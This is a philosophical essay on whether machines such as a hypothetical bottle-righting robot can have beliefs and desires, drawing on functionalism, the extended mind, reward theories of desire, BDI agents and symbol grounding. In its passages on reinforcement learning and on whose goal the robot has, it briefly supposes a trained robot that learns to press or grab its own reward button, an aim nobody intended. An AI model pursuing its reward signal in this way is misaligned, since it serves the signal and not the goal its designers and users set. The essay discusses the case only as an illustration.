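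But people can quickly derive things they don't yet believe. A number is divisible by 3 only if the sum of its digits is, so anyone who knows this rule can work out in a moment that 112 is not divisible by 3. Schwitzgebel doubts that most people who know the rule believed this about 112 before doing the sum. Counting everything that follows from a person's beliefs as something they believe, however long the derivation, would be even worse. *Belief and Incompleteness*, a paper on how programs should reason about one another's beliefs, describes two hypothetical chess programs that make this mistake. Because both know the rules and chess is finite, they conclude that they must already know whether White can force a win, and that there is no reason to play.

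We could say that the robot tacitly believes whatever its program can derive within a time limit, such as a tenth of a second. But then a faster processor would give it new beliefs about the table even if nothing in the store had changed.

Schwitzgebel adds that nobody knows how to test which of Cynthia's beliefs are the core ones. She may have stored "there's beer in the fridge" or "there's Lucky Lager in the fridge", or both, or neither. He concludes that the distinction between core and derived beliefs is a fake one that the theory can't do without. This is less of a problem for the robot, because an engineer can read its memory. But he is right that the distinction matters little to what we would say somebody believes. If the robot stored "bottle 3 is not upright" and derived "bottle 3 is on its side" when needed, we would explain its behaviour in the same way.

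Daniel Dennett described a harder case in 1977. The designer of one chess program had criticised a rival program by saying, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." This was useful to know, because an opponent could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. Yet nothing in the program, at any level, meant anything like "I should get my queen out early". *On Being Inexplicit* (Chandler, 2000) links such cases to Dennett's view that beliefs need not be inner states that cause behaviour.

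Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, explains how a chess program could develop a habit of bringing its queen out too early. It might consider the lower-ranked pieces first and turn to the queen only when no other move scores well enough. If the scoring favours aggressive moves, which are rare in the opening, the program will turn to the queen too soon. Alternatively, the habit may depend partly on the program's opponents. If it fights for the centre with poor tactics, good players may exploit them until only the queen can protect its knights. Cummins compares this with directions to his house that consist of turns and a parked car to look for. The directions lead to the house without containing its address, but they lead somewhere else if the car has moved.

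Cummins denies that the program believes it should bring out its queen in any of these cases. He would deny it even if the program contained an instruction to do so, because executing a rule is different from believing it. A rubber band stretches when somebody pulls it without believing any rule about stretching. For a representation to count as a belief, Cummins requires at least that it exist while the program is running, be available as a premise in reasoning, and be open to assessment against evidence. The habit of bringing out the queen meets none of these conditions, but the program's record of where the pieces stand comes close to meeting all three.

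The robot's engineer could put the statement that unstoppered bottles leak in the belief store, or write an instruction into the program to lift such bottles first. Either way, the arm would go to bottle 3 first. But the stored statement, with suitable rules for using it, would also let the program do two things that the instruction alone would not. The program could infer from a dry table around a fallen bottle that the bottle must have a stopper after all, and it could drop the statement if many unstoppered bottles fell without leaking.

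Cummins seems right about the queen, because the designer's remark predicts only one habit and nothing else about the program suggests the belief. Some human beliefs may still be patterns of behaviour with no stored sentence behind them, as Dennett thinks. That would not count against the robot, because the argument for machine belief requires only that some records work as beliefs.

### What Amazon knows

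Chopra and White (2005), in *Attribution of Knowledge to Artificial Agents and Their Principals*, proposed an analysis of knowledge for legal cases that turn on what a company's software has on record. They developed it in their book *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents*. As Chopra, in *Artificial Agents and Knowledge as Tractably Accessible, Usable Information*, sets it out, an artificial agent knows that p if and only if

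1. p is true;
2. the agent has ready access to the information that p;
3. it can use that information to do its job;
4. it acquired access to the information by a reliable process.

Chopra's example is a customer who says that Amazon knows their shipping address. On this analysis, the customer is right only if the stored address is correct. The website's software must also be able to retrieve the address from its databases without an impossibly long search, and use it to send the customer books. The address must have reached the databases in the right way, through code that reads the order form, checks the data and passes them on uncorrupted, and not by a fluke.

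An address does not have to be correct for the software to *believe* it. If the customer moves house and forgets to update the account, Amazon no longer knows where they live, but the software still treats the old address as correct and sends parcels there. If a friend made the same mistake because their address book was out of date, we would say they had a false belief. The software does need to be able to access and use the record, or the record could not work as a belief at all. The reliability condition also applies, but in a weaker form. One entry that got into the database by accident could still work as a belief, just as a person can believe something because they misheard a remark. But if most entries got there by accident, the database as a whole would not be keeping track of anything.

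The four conditions do not require inference or revision. Lipton points out that anyone who knows something also believes it. So if the conditions are enough for knowledge, an ordinary database has beliefs merely because its software can find an entry and use it for one purpose. Someone who thinks this makes belief too easy to have can still accept the analysis for legal purposes. Chopra and White call it a pragmatic account of when to attribute knowledge, and a court may have good reason to treat a company as knowing what its software can readily retrieve, whether or not the software believes anything.

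### Otto's notebook

Chopra and White start with an example from Andy Clark, in which a passer-by asks whether you know the time and you say "yes" while still reaching for your phone. Clark and Chalmers, in *The Extended Mind* (1998), argue that a belief can be stored outside the body. Inga hears of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he learns in a notebook that he carries everywhere. He hears of the exhibition, looks up the address in his notebook, and walks to 53rd Street too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry plays the same role for him as memory does for her.

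The most common reply is that Otto at first believed only that the address was in the notebook, and formed a belief about the museum's location when he read the address. In *Memento's Revenge*, Clark answers that we could equally say Inga at first believed only that the address was in her memory. In both cases the extra step would complicate the explanation for no benefit, because Inga uses her memory without thinking about it and Otto is so used to his notebook that he uses it the same way.

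Clark and Chalmers point to four features of Otto's case that set his notebook apart from other handy sources of information. He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it would be relevant, he can easily get the information in it, he automatically accepts what he finds, and he consciously accepted it when he wrote it down. They are unsure whether the last is necessary, because a person might acquire a belief subliminally. Using the other three, Clark later ruled out a book in his home library. He also ruled out a phone with access to Google, reasoning that people do not automatically accept what they find there.

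Clark and Chalmers think that what matters is whether the information is available when it is needed. Otto cannot consult his notebook in the shower, and somebody might steal it, but Inga's memory is also unavailable while she is asleep, and drink or a surgeon could damage it. If Clark and Chalmers are right, it makes no difference whether the robot's belief store is on a chip inside its casing or on a computer in the next room, as long as the connection is dependable.

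Adams and Aizawa open *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* with a joke in which Clark explains that a pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4 because it was coupled to a mathematician. The joke illustrates what they call the *coupling-constitution fallacy*, the mistake of inferring that one thing is part of another because the two interact closely. A nerve makes a muscle contract, for example, but is not part of the muscle. In *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, Clark replies that a single neuron in a monkey's visual system does not think either, though it belongs to a system that does. He claims only that the notebook is part of a system that believes. This answers the joke, but Clark still has to show that reliable access and trust are enough to make something part of such a system.

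One of Adams and Aizawa's two tests for whether a process is cognitive is that it must involve some non-derived content. The marks on a shopping list don't qualify, because their meaning comes from convention. Clark replies that part of a mental process can have conventional content. People can reason by picturing overlapping circles, and it is a convention that the overlap stands for the members that two sets share. Adams and Aizawa answer that convention fixes what the circles on paper mean, but that this doesn't explain what gives the mental image its meaning. Clark also imagines Martians whose brains store pictures of printed words and read them later. He thinks we would readily count that storage as part of their minds, although the words are as conventional as those in Otto's notebook.

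The other test concerns how the process works. Human memory has regularities that notebooks do not share. Robert Rupert makes a similar point in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition* (2004). People who have learned one set of word pairs find it harder to learn a new set that matches the same words with different partners. Otto has no such difficulty with his notebook, because he can cross out one entry and write another. Rupert prefers to say that Otto's thinking depends heavily on his notebook but takes place in his head.

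Clark suspects that the processes inside the head differ from one another as much as they differ from Otto's use of his notebook, but he thinks a science of the mind could still cover them all. Mark Rowlands thinks the critics have misread Clark and Chalmers as saying that an outer process is cognitive if it is similar enough to an inner one. Clark and Chalmers ask whether we would count the process as cognitive if it went on in a head, and the Martian example shows that the head need not be much like ours. Requiring the quirks of human memory would exclude the notebook, but it would also be chauvinist in Block's sense.

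Even so, Otto's case supports only the narrow claim that a record can work as a belief wherever it is stored. Otto can read and already has many beliefs in his head, so the entry about the museum joins a system that has beliefs whether or not we count the notebook entries among them. The robot has no such system for its records to join. Clark can grant Adams and Aizawa that the process as a whole must include some non-derived content, because Otto's brain can supply it. In the robot, that content would have to come from the way the records are connected to the camera, the arm and the table.

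### Contradictory and stale entries, and finding what is relevant

People often have conflicting beliefs, but they do not believe everything as a result. In classical logic, every sentence follows from a contradiction. Suppose that a second camera with a poor view leads the program to write "bottle 3 is not on its side" while the store still contains the earlier record, "bottle 3 is on its side". The earlier record implies that either bottle 3 is on its side or the table is on fire. Combined with the new entry, this implies that the table is on fire. The derivation takes two steps, so if the robot tacitly believes whatever it can quickly derive, it believes that the table is on fire. Schwitzgebel makes the same objection to the theory of tacit belief in people. An engineer can avoid the result by restricting the rules of inference or making the program settle conflicts in favour of the better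 camera. The robot's beliefs then depend on how the program manages the store as well as on what the store contains.

A more ordinary fault is that entries go stale. When the program changes the record of bottle 3 to "upright", the entry "bottle 3 is leaking" stays in the store unless something removes it. The program can remove that entry if it has recorded which others the entry was derived from, but somebody has to build that in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same problem for sentences in the head. Changing "the mountain peak is 15 km north of the river" to "20 km" leaves every other sentence unchanged, including any about the peak's distance from the coast. Moving the mountain on a map changes all those distances at once. Some philosophers therefore think beliefs are more like maps than sentences.

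The robot could keep a map of the table and read distances from it as needed. But a map has trouble representing that *some* bottle has fallen without showing which one, and a single map cannot easily hold two conflicting positions for the same bottle. People can easily do both. They also forget to update their beliefs, so an occasional outdated entry does not disqualify a store from holding beliefs. But if the robot never followed up the consequences of a change, it would be much less like a believer.

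The hardest problem is finding the right record at the right time. In *The Notebook*, a short story in Philosophy Now, Otto fills his notebook until it is hard to search, and his nephew replaces it with a database on a laptop. The database helps when Otto knows what to look up, but when Inga heard about an exhibition, the address came to mind without a search.

A program cannot check every combination of records. With 1,000 records, there are 499,500 pairs that might together imply something useful, and more than 166 million sets of three. An index narrows the search, such as by finding every record about bottle 3. But a record that the table was waxed this morning does not mention bottle 3, even though the wax may determine whether the bottle will slide when the arm touches it. Fodor himself stressed that almost any belief can turn out to be relevant to almost any other, and he doubted that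 anyone knew how a computational mind could cope with this. The same problem arises for today's language agents, whose memory files contain far more text to search.

Chopra says it is implausible to attribute knowledge to an agent that would need an intractable search to find the information. The same limit applies to belief, in people as well as machines. Clark and Chalmers would hesitate to say that someone believes the museum is on 53rd Street if she could recall the address only with a psychotherapist's help.

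## How a stored goal can work as a desire

The sentence "bottle 3 is on its side" makes the arm lift the bottle when the sentence is in the belief store, but lay the bottle down when it is in the goal store. So, as with Anscombe's two shopping lists, the words can't be what makes one entry like a belief and the other like a desire. Anscombe distinguished the lists by where the mistake lies. If the customer comes home with the wrong things, she wrote, "the mistake is not in the list but in the man's performance" (quoted in Sobel and Copp 2001, *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*).

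A mistake is a failure to do what one should. Functionalists need a difference in what beliefs and desires actually cause, and that difference is harder to find than it appears from the lists.

### Direction of fit as a causal difference

In 1994, Michael Smith proposed a causal definition of belief and desire. On his account, a belief that bottle 3 is upright tends to disappear when the bottle appears to the believer not to be upright. A desire that the bottle be upright tends to survive that perception and to dispose its owner to set it upright. The robot seems to fit this definition, since a new image can remove its record that the bottle is upright but not its goal of having the bottle upright.

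Sobel and Copp object that nothing suitable can serve as the perception. Using the belief that not p would make the definition of belief circular. "Perceiving that the road is wet" also involves belief, since we wouldn't say someone perceives this unless she believed it. Smith's phrase avoids this problem by covering mere appearances, but people often ignore appearances. An experienced driver who sees what look like puddles on a hot road has no tendency to stop believing that the road is dry. Desires can also fail the test, by disappearing when they should persist. Sue wants her football team to win, but stops wanting this whenever the team starts losing.

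Sobel and Copp also consider allowing the new state to be any state with the content that not p. But a new desire not to visit Paris tends to displace an intention to visit Paris, so a state that gives way to a new one need not be a belief. They also reject defining beliefs as states that *should* give way to evidence. In their view, a state should give way to evidence because it is a belief, so this can't be what makes it one.

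The robot avoids part of the problem, because an engineer can specify the relevant images as patterns of light on the camera's sensor, without mentioning belief. The problem returns if the program learns to discard images spoilt by glare. Whether an image removes a record then depends on other records about the lighting, so the definition must include those records too. Lewis's method allows this, since it defines all the mental terms of a theory together, but direction of fit is then only one part of a much longer definition. Sobel and Copp could accept that, because they think a plausible functionalism would distinguish beliefs from desires by several broad differences, including their roles in inference.

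Persisting despite contrary evidence is not enough to make a stored sentence a desire. The robot has a rule that unstoppered bottles leak when they are on their side. Nothing in the program can change this rule, so it stays the same however many images show a dry table, as a desire would. But the rule never makes the arm spill wine to make the world match it, and the program uses it as a premise, so it is more like a belief that the robot can't revise.

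### Goal settings and utilities

*Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) defines desires as representations of a target state, rankings of such states, or assignments of utility to them. The robot's setting, "all bottles upright", is a target state. The program can use it to tell whether a situation meets the goal, but not to work out how much effort or risk righting a fallen bottle is worth.

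Suppose a bottle is half hidden behind a jug, and the program estimates a probability of 0.8 that the bottle is on its side. The program assigns a value of 5 to righting a fallen bottle and −2 to disturbing an upright one, and it subtracts 1 for moving the arm.

| | Bottle is on its side (0.8) | Bottle is upright (0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Move the arm | 5 − 1 = 4 | −2 − 1 = −3 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

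The expected value of moving is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × (−3) = 2.6, so the program moves the arm. For any probability p that the bottle is on its side, the expected value of moving is 4p − 3(1 − p), or 7p − 3, which is above 0 when p is above 3/7, or about 0.43. So if p is 0.45, the robot reaches for the bottle even though it is probably standing. A program that first recorded the more likely position and then compared that record with the goal would leave the bottle alone.

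The numbers also give the robot's desires different strengths. If disturbing an upright bottle were worth −20, the arm would stay still at a probability of 0.8 and move only above 0.84. But someone watching the motionless arm could explain it equally well by the original values and a probability of 0.4. A single choice can't show which explanation is right, but many choices can reveal more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) cites a result from decision theory that a large enough set of a rational person's preferences determines their relative strengths. Only the relative strengths matter, since doubling every number in the table would change none of the robot's choices.

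A desire can also lose some of its effect on action without becoming weaker. In the encyclopedia's example, a very sleepy person is less disposed to act for a child's welfare but wants it just as much. A utility function can represent this difference. If the penalty for moving rises from 1 to 4 because the battery is low, moving is worth −0.4 and the arm stays still, although righting the bottle is still worth 5.

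The 5 and the −2 need not be entries in a goal store. Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, point out that a program can compute its objectives or their priorities when it needs them, without storing them. Even as constants in a line of code, the numbers could function as a desire, because changing them would alter the robot's choices much as a change in priorities alters a person's.

### Reward

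In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries actions, receives a number called the *reward* after each one, and changes itself to increase its total reward over time. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who wrote the standard textbook, hold that we can think of goals as the maximisation of reward. Haas discusses this claim in *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers. Training of this kind can make it seem that the machine wants reward.

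Suppose an engineer replaces the robot's hand-written rules with a learning program, and presses a button that sends a reward signal of 5 each time the arm rights a bottle. The signal makes the program more likely to repeat whatever led up to it. The robot need not have any record of the button, and if the engineer unplugs the button after training, the arm will keep righting bottles. Another robot with the same training might have learned to do whatever gets the button pressed. Their training scores could be identical, but only the second would go for the button if somebody left it within reach. The reward explains how each robot got its aim, whether or not the robot aims at the reward.

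Some learning programs also store estimates of the reward in each situation and consult them before acting. Those estimates work much like the utilities in the table. The reward signal can't work this way because it arrives only after the arm has moved.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Timothy Schroeder holds that to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning. The creature desires the thing it treats as a reward, such as food, and not the learning signal. A review of his book *Three Faces of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews sets out one of his arguments. A reward in the ordinary sense is something one desires, so if learning theory shows what rewards are, it will also show what desires are. This argument works only if "reward" means the same thing in learning theory as it does in ordinary use, which is open to doubt.

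On Schroeder's theory, it matters how the robot gets its reward. When the engineer presses the button, the engineer rather than the robot recognises an upright bottle and treats it as a reward. If the program instead calculates the reward from its own record that a bottle is upright, the robot uses a representation of upright bottles to drive its learning, as the theory requires. Tan argues in *Can machines have desires?* that the theory makes the idea of machine desires much less counterintuitive.

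In *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, Pober (2024) thinks the reward theory identifies desire with the wrong state. The brain's reward system compares the reward it receives with the reward it expected, and learns from the difference. Schroeder and his co-author Nomy Arpaly identify desires with the part of the system that registers received reward, while Pober identifies them with the part that predicts it. His example is Marge, who is disgusted by the thought of frog legs, tries them to please her host, and loves them. The original theory seems to imply that she wanted frog legs all along. Similarly, on that theory a new robot would desire upright bottles as soon as the engineer installed the reward rule, whereas on Pober's version it would first have to learn to expect reward from them.

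Both versions have consequences that are hard to accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that, on Schroeder's theory, a creature that could neither move nor feel might still desire sunny days. Also, if the engineer switches off the learning once the robot performs well, the robot seems to lose its desire for upright bottles, although it still rights them exactly as before. That is a serious drawback if the point of ascribing desires to the robot is to explain what it does.

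### Goals that come from learning

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, uses reinforcement learning to explain why some trained machines have goals and others do not. One of his examples is AlexNet, a program from 2012 that sorts images into 1,000 categories. During training, it classifies an image and then adjusts itself using the correct label. Its answer has no effect on which image comes next. DQN, a program from 2015 that learned to play Atari games, receives the game score as its reward, and its moves affect what happens next in the game. To score well, it has to learn moves that earn no points immediately but make later points possible. Butlin calls such behaviour *instrumental*. He says that DQN has a goal, while AlexNet has only a function, as a heart does.

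DQN's method, *Q-learning*, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that will follow from taking action a in situation s. After each action, it changes the estimate in the direction of the error:

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward just received, γ is a discount on later rewards, and Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best action in the new situation. Suppose bottle 1 blocks the way to bottle 3. Moving bottle 1 aside earns nothing, while righting bottle 3 earns 5 and ends the attempt. All the estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and the program corrects half of each error. On the first attempt, the error for righting bottle 3 is 5, so its estimate rises to 2.5. On the second attempt, the error for moving bottle 1 aside is 0 + 0.9 × 2.5 − 0 = 2.25, so its estimate rises to 1.125. The robot has begun to value moving bottle 1 because doing so leads to righting bottle 3.

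By this standard, the original bottle robot has no goal, because an engineer wrote its rules. Butlin says the same of a robot programmed to move efficiently through a particular maze, and of a program that learns to copy a reinforcement learner from examples of the right moves. Even if the copy behaved exactly like the reinforcement learner, he would count only the reinforcement learner as an agent. He would still count it as an agent after it stopped learning, because the right kind of learning had produced its behaviour.

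Butlin cares about history because it can set a standard of success. A heart that pumps badly is failing because evolution selected hearts for pumping, and he thinks learning can set standards for a whole machine in a similar way. A functionalist who defines desire by present causes and effects will deny that two robots with the same program can want different things. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because Butlin says his account is not meant to explain what it is for a person to have a goal in mind. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (Butlin 2023), he argues that learners which use a model of their surroundings to search ahead can do something we may reasonably call acting for reasons.

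### Belief-desire-intention programs

Belief-desire-intention programs are designed to store beliefs and desires separately, and they add a third state, intention. The idea came from Michael Bratman, who argued in 1987 that intentions play a role that beliefs and desires can't play alone. Bridewell (2022) explains in *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems* that an intention stores the result of deciding, commits the person to it, and gives them something to plan around. Someone who has decided to walk to the bakery can plan on sandwiches for tomorrow, but can't buy more than they can carry. Michael Georgeff and Amy Lansky built an early system of this kind, the Procedural Reasoning System, in 1987.

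de Silva, Meneguzzi and Logan, in *BDI Agent Architectures*, describe the cycle that such programs repeat. In the bottle robot it would go like this.

1. The camera detects that bottle 3 has fallen, and the program adds this event to a queue.
2. The program updates its belief database, which now contains "bottle 3 is on its side".
3. The new record conflicts with the goal "all bottles upright", so the program searches its library for a plan that serves the goal and suits the circumstances. It finds "if a bottle has fallen and nothing is in the way, reach, grip and lift", and adopts the plan as an intention.
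4. The arm carries out one step, reaching, and the cycle starts again.

The intention remains on the next cycle, so the program can go on to "grip" without choosing a plan again. When bottle 3 is upright, the intention ends but the goal remains. De Silva and colleagues call a goal that persists in this way a *maintenance goal*. A program drops an *achievement goal*, such as "move bottle 3 to the tray", once it believes the goal has been achieved.

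Rao and Georgeff explain why a program needs intentions as well as desires. If it reconsidered everything at each step, the situation might change before it finished deciding, and if it always carried out its plans to the end, it might act on outdated information. So it keeps its chosen plan and reconsiders only when something important changes. Suppose somebody takes bottle 3 away while the arm is reaching for it. A *blindly committed* robot would not update the record and would keep reaching. A *single-minded* one would update the record and give up the plan. An *open-minded* one would also give up the plan if its desires changed.

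Rao and Georgeff's example was OASIS, an air-traffic system then on trial at Sydney airport. Such a system may have to land one aircraft at 19:00, land another at 19:01, and land as many as possible, and it may be unable to do all three. Rao and Georgeff therefore allow desires to conflict, as people's do, and use intentions to record what the system has chosen.

Not everyone accepts Bratman's picture, even for people. *Plans, Planning, and Intention* (2026) questions his claims that forming an intention comes before planning and ends deliberation, and that it turns a person's reasoning from ends to means. It argues that reinforcement learning gives reason to doubt both claims. For instance, a program that compares whole sequences of actions by their expected reward chooses its end and its means together.

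### Are the names earned?

Drew McDermott, a computer scientist, complained about names like these in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (McDermott 1976). He thought a researcher who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" begs the question. In a passage quoted in *wishful mnemonics* (2023), he suggests calling it "G0034" instead and seeing whether the researcher can still persuade anyone that it implements some part of understanding. *Truly Part of You* gives another of his examples, a program that records that happiness is a state of mind. If "state of mind" is renamed "G1073", the record looks much less impressive, because the program contains nothing about happiness beyond the name.

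The robot's stores do better on this test. Suppose somebody renames the belief, goal and intention stores G1, G2 and G3. An engineer who watched the program run could still work out which store was which, because camera images rewrite G1 but not G2, and a conflict between G1 and G2 adds an entry to G3 that guides the arm until the conflict ends. But if "bottle 3" were also renamed "G17", the engineer would have to look at what was in front of the camera to find out that G17 had anything to do with bottles.

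The goal entry also meets a causal test that List uses for mental states. A state is the *difference-making cause* of an action if the agent would not have acted without it, and would still have acted with it in similar circumstances. The arm would not lift bottle 3 without the entry "all bottles upright", but with it the arm would still lift the bottle if the bottle lay a few centimetres to the left, or if the entry were at a different address in memory. But the arm's power switch passes this test too, so passing it isn't enough to show that a state is a desire.

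Readers may still infer too much from the words "belief", "desire" and "intention". Bridewell says that their meaning in belief-desire-intention programs is related to the everyday one but much less rich. If we know what a person plans to do, we can predict which objects and events will matter to them, but we may not be able to do the same for such a program. McDermott's test also helps here because it separates what the program does from what a reader expects of anything called a desire.

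### Whose goal is it?

Where a goal came from doesn't settle whose goal it is. People don't choose their first desires, and some, such as those for food and gentle touch, may be innate, yet a baby's wish to be held is the baby's own. The engineer put "all bottles upright" in the goal store because a customer wanted a tidy table, but that alone doesn't show that the only desires involved are the engineer's and the customer's. How the entry gets its meaning is a separate question, about derived intentionality.

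The robot's goal can also conflict with what its designer wants. If the engineer lays the bottles down for the night and forgets to change the setting, the arm will stand them all up again. The setting explains this behavior, not what the engineer wants now. A learning robot that grabs its reward button may even have an aim nobody wanted it to have.

The robot has less control over its goals than most people have over theirs. It can derive a new goal as a means to one it already has, such as getting bottle 1 out of the way, but it can't acquire a new goal for its own sake. It also has no desires about its own desires, which Harry Frankfurt thought essential to being a person. But a dog lacks such desires too and still wants things, so lacking them would not stop the robot from wanting things.

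### Wanting and being disposed to act

According to the most widely held theory, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about. A tic does not meet this definition. The robot changes its route to reach a fallen bottle, but if a worn joint made its arm knock over glasses on the left of the table, it would not change its route to reach a glass that the arm had missed.

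Warren Quinn thought that even a flexible disposition was not enough for a desire. Pober describes Quinn's example of Radioman, who is disposed to turn on every radio he comes across. Radioman gets no pleasure from this and can give no reason for it, and it seems wrong to say that he wants the radios on. This is also a fair description of the robot, with bottles in place of radios.

The philosopher Chris Heathwood distinguishes two senses of "desire". In one sense, people want to do whatever they are disposed to do, including going to a dull meeting. In the other, they want only what they find attractive. He thinks only the second kind of desire makes a life go better when it is satisfied. The robot could have desires in the first sense without having any in the second.

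If attraction is a disposition to feel pleasure, a machine would have to be conscious to have desires in the second sense. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, doubt that desire in general requires this. They think that someone could act from a moral desire to do their duty without any pleasure, and that we could know that visiting aliens had desires while remaining unsure whether they were conscious. The duty example is not decisive, because a man who visits a difficult relative out of duty may well say that he didn't want to go. The aliens are a better example, because their desires might best explain why they came.

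Attraction may also involve more than pleasure. T. M. Scanlon describes a kind of desire in which a person's attention keeps returning to reasons in favour of something. An engineer could make the robot's camera keep returning to fallen bottles, but this would not make the robot treat anything as a reason in their favour.

Another objection is that living things want food and warmth because they need them, whereas the robot does not need the bottle to be upright. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists as a platitude about desire that creatures tend to want what they need to survive and reproduce. An engineer could give the robot a goal that serves the robot itself, such as keeping its battery above 20 per cent. But a flat battery does not destroy the robot the way starvation kills an animal, because somebody can recharge it later.

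People want plenty of things they don't need, such as gin or a win for their team, so not every desire serves a need. Someone might still hold that only a creature with needs can have desires at all. Butlin sets aside biological accounts of agency because he wants one that can apply to machines. Those who prefer the biological accounts would have to explain why a state that persists, guides the choice of means and competes with other goals must also belong to a living body to count as a desire.

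## How sensors and actions give stored states their content

An engineer could copy the bottle robot's program and memory into a machine that stands up wooden skittles shaped like bottles. The entry "bottle 3 is on its side" would combine with the same rules and send the same signals to an arm, but if it were about anything, it would be about a skittle. So an entry's role inside a machine may explain what the machine does without determining what the entry is about. This matters for whether the robot could have a belief about bottle 3, because a state can't be that belief unless it is about that bottle. What the entry is about must depend partly on something outside the program, whether that is what the camera sees, what the arm moves, or how the entry got there.

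### Words explained by other words

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), Harnad imagines someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Looking up one unknown character leads only to more of them. Someone who already speaks another language might eventually work out the meanings from that language and their knowledge of the world, as people who decipher ancient scripts do, but someone with no first language could not. Harnad thinks the same is true of a program that only manipulates symbols by their shapes. People can interpret its symbols, but the meaning comes from those people, as it does with the words in a book. The *symbol grounding problem* is how a system's symbols could have a meaning that doesn't depend on outside interpreters or on other symbols.

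Harnad says that expecting a camera to give a machine's symbols their meaning badly underestimates how hard it is to pick out the right objects from the patterns of light they produce. He proposes building symbols from two kinds of sensory representation. An *iconic representation* is a copy of the sensory pattern. Comparing two such copies lets a machine tell two inputs apart, but a copy no more means a horse than a camera image does. A *categorical representation* keeps only the features that distinguish horses from everything the machine might confuse with them, and a neural network could learn these features from examples and corrections. The machine can then name the category and combine that name with others. If "horse" and "stripes" are both grounded this way, "zebra" can mean a horse with stripes, and the machine could recognise a zebra the first time it met one.

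Roboticists have tried to link symbols to perception. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) mentions Roy's simulation of robots acquiring language through sight and hearing, and Steels's claim that the symbol grounding problem has to some extent been solved. Searle, however, thinks a camera would only give the program more symbols to manipulate. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that Searle's criticism also covers neural networks, whereas Harnad criticized only symbolic programs and thought a hybrid of the two could solve their problem.

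Harnad describes the connection between a grounded name and its objects as purely causal. But a record has many causes. A bottle, the light it reflects and the pattern on the camera's sensor all help cause the robot's entry, so we still need a reason to say that the entry is about the bottle rather than the light or the pattern.

### Twin Earth and the reach of a role

In 1975 Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the clear liquid in its lakes and taps is a compound called XYZ instead of H2O. Suppose a person on Earth who knows no chemistry has a double on Twin Earth, and the two are alike inside their heads in every relevant way. Both call the liquid "water". Putnam held that the person on Earth is talking about H2O and the double about XYZ, so what is in their heads can't determine what they mean.

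Suppose two robots from the same production line stand at matching tables, and each has the record "bottle 3 is on its side". While both cameras are turned away, someone stands the bottle on the first table upright. The first robot's record is now false and the second's is still true, although their memories are still identical.

Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, separates the *narrow* content that such duplicates share from the *wide* content that depends on which things they refer to. Narrow content is often better for predicting behaviour. Two people who each think "I am in danger of being run over" are thinking about different people, but both will jump aside. The truth of each thought depends on its wide content.

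The same division applies to functional roles. Block's roles stop at the skin, with stimulation of the senses as inputs and bodily movements as outputs. *(Nonsolipsistic) conceptual role semantics* (Harman, 1987) defends roles that extend to the things people perceive and act on, so that part of what makes a concept the concept of red is its use in seeing red objects. Block calls these roles *long-armed* and his own *short-armed*. The platitudes that defined the robot's belief gave it a long-armed role because they were about a bottle lying in front of the camera. Platitudes about only a pattern of light would have fitted the skittle machine too.

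Block doubts that long arms are an alternative. Suppose an astronaut from Earth lands in a lake on Twin Earth and radios home "Surrounded by water". The astronaut is looking at XYZ and swimming in it, which seems to make the message true. Harman agrees with Putnam that it is false, so he appeals to the liquid the astronaut *normally* uses the word for. He also counts what experts know, to explain how somebody who can't tell elms from beeches can still mean elms by "elm". Block thinks that with these additions the outer part of the role becomes an ordinary theory of reference. He prefers two factors, a short-armed role for narrow content and a separate theory of what our words and thoughts refer to.

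Both versions need to explain how a state is connected to the world. Fred Dretske complained that turning the crank faster won't make ice cream if you haven't put in any cream, by which he meant the relation between a system's elements and outside situations. Block answers that his theory includes this relation. Rapaport, in *Holism, Conceptual-Role Semantics, and Syntactic Semantics*, takes the opposite view, that an expression's meaning for the system that uses it is its role among the system's other expressions. That may explain how the two robots would reason alike, but it doesn't explain what makes only one of their records false.

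### Information and error

Dretske's own theory begins with a definition of information, which *Some Offhand Commentary on Fred Dretske's Knowledge and the Flow of Information* quotes. A signal r carries the information that s is F when

P(s is F | r, k) = 1, while P(s is F | k) < 1.

Here s is the thing in question, F is a property it might have, and k is what the receiver already knows. The signal must make it certain that s is F, and k alone must not be enough to do so.

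For example, suppose the robot's microphone picks up a thud showing that exactly one of the three bottles has fallen. Given this k, the probability that bottle 3 fell is 1/3. The camera then shows bottles 1 and 2 standing, which raises the probability to 1. The image therefore carries the information that bottle 3 is on its side, even though bottle 3 isn't in it. For a robot with no microphone, the same image wouldn't carry that information.

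Suppes, in *Probability and information*, thinks Dretske was wrong to require a probability of exactly 1, though he doesn't consider the mistake fatal. Real cameras give a probability of 1 only if we assume that the lens is clean, the wiring is sound and so on. Dretske assumes this by treating such things as fixed *channel conditions*. A lower threshold also causes a problem. If 0.95 were enough, the robot could have the information that bottle 1 is upright, that bottle 2 is upright, and so on for twenty bottles. But if the errors were independent, the chance that all twenty were upright would be only about 0.36, so the robot would lack the information that they all were.

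The more serious difficulty is that information can't be false, whereas beliefs can. If an image carries the information that bottle 3 is on its side, then bottle 3 is on its side. So if the content of the robot's record were just the information it carried, the robot could never be wrong about a bottle.

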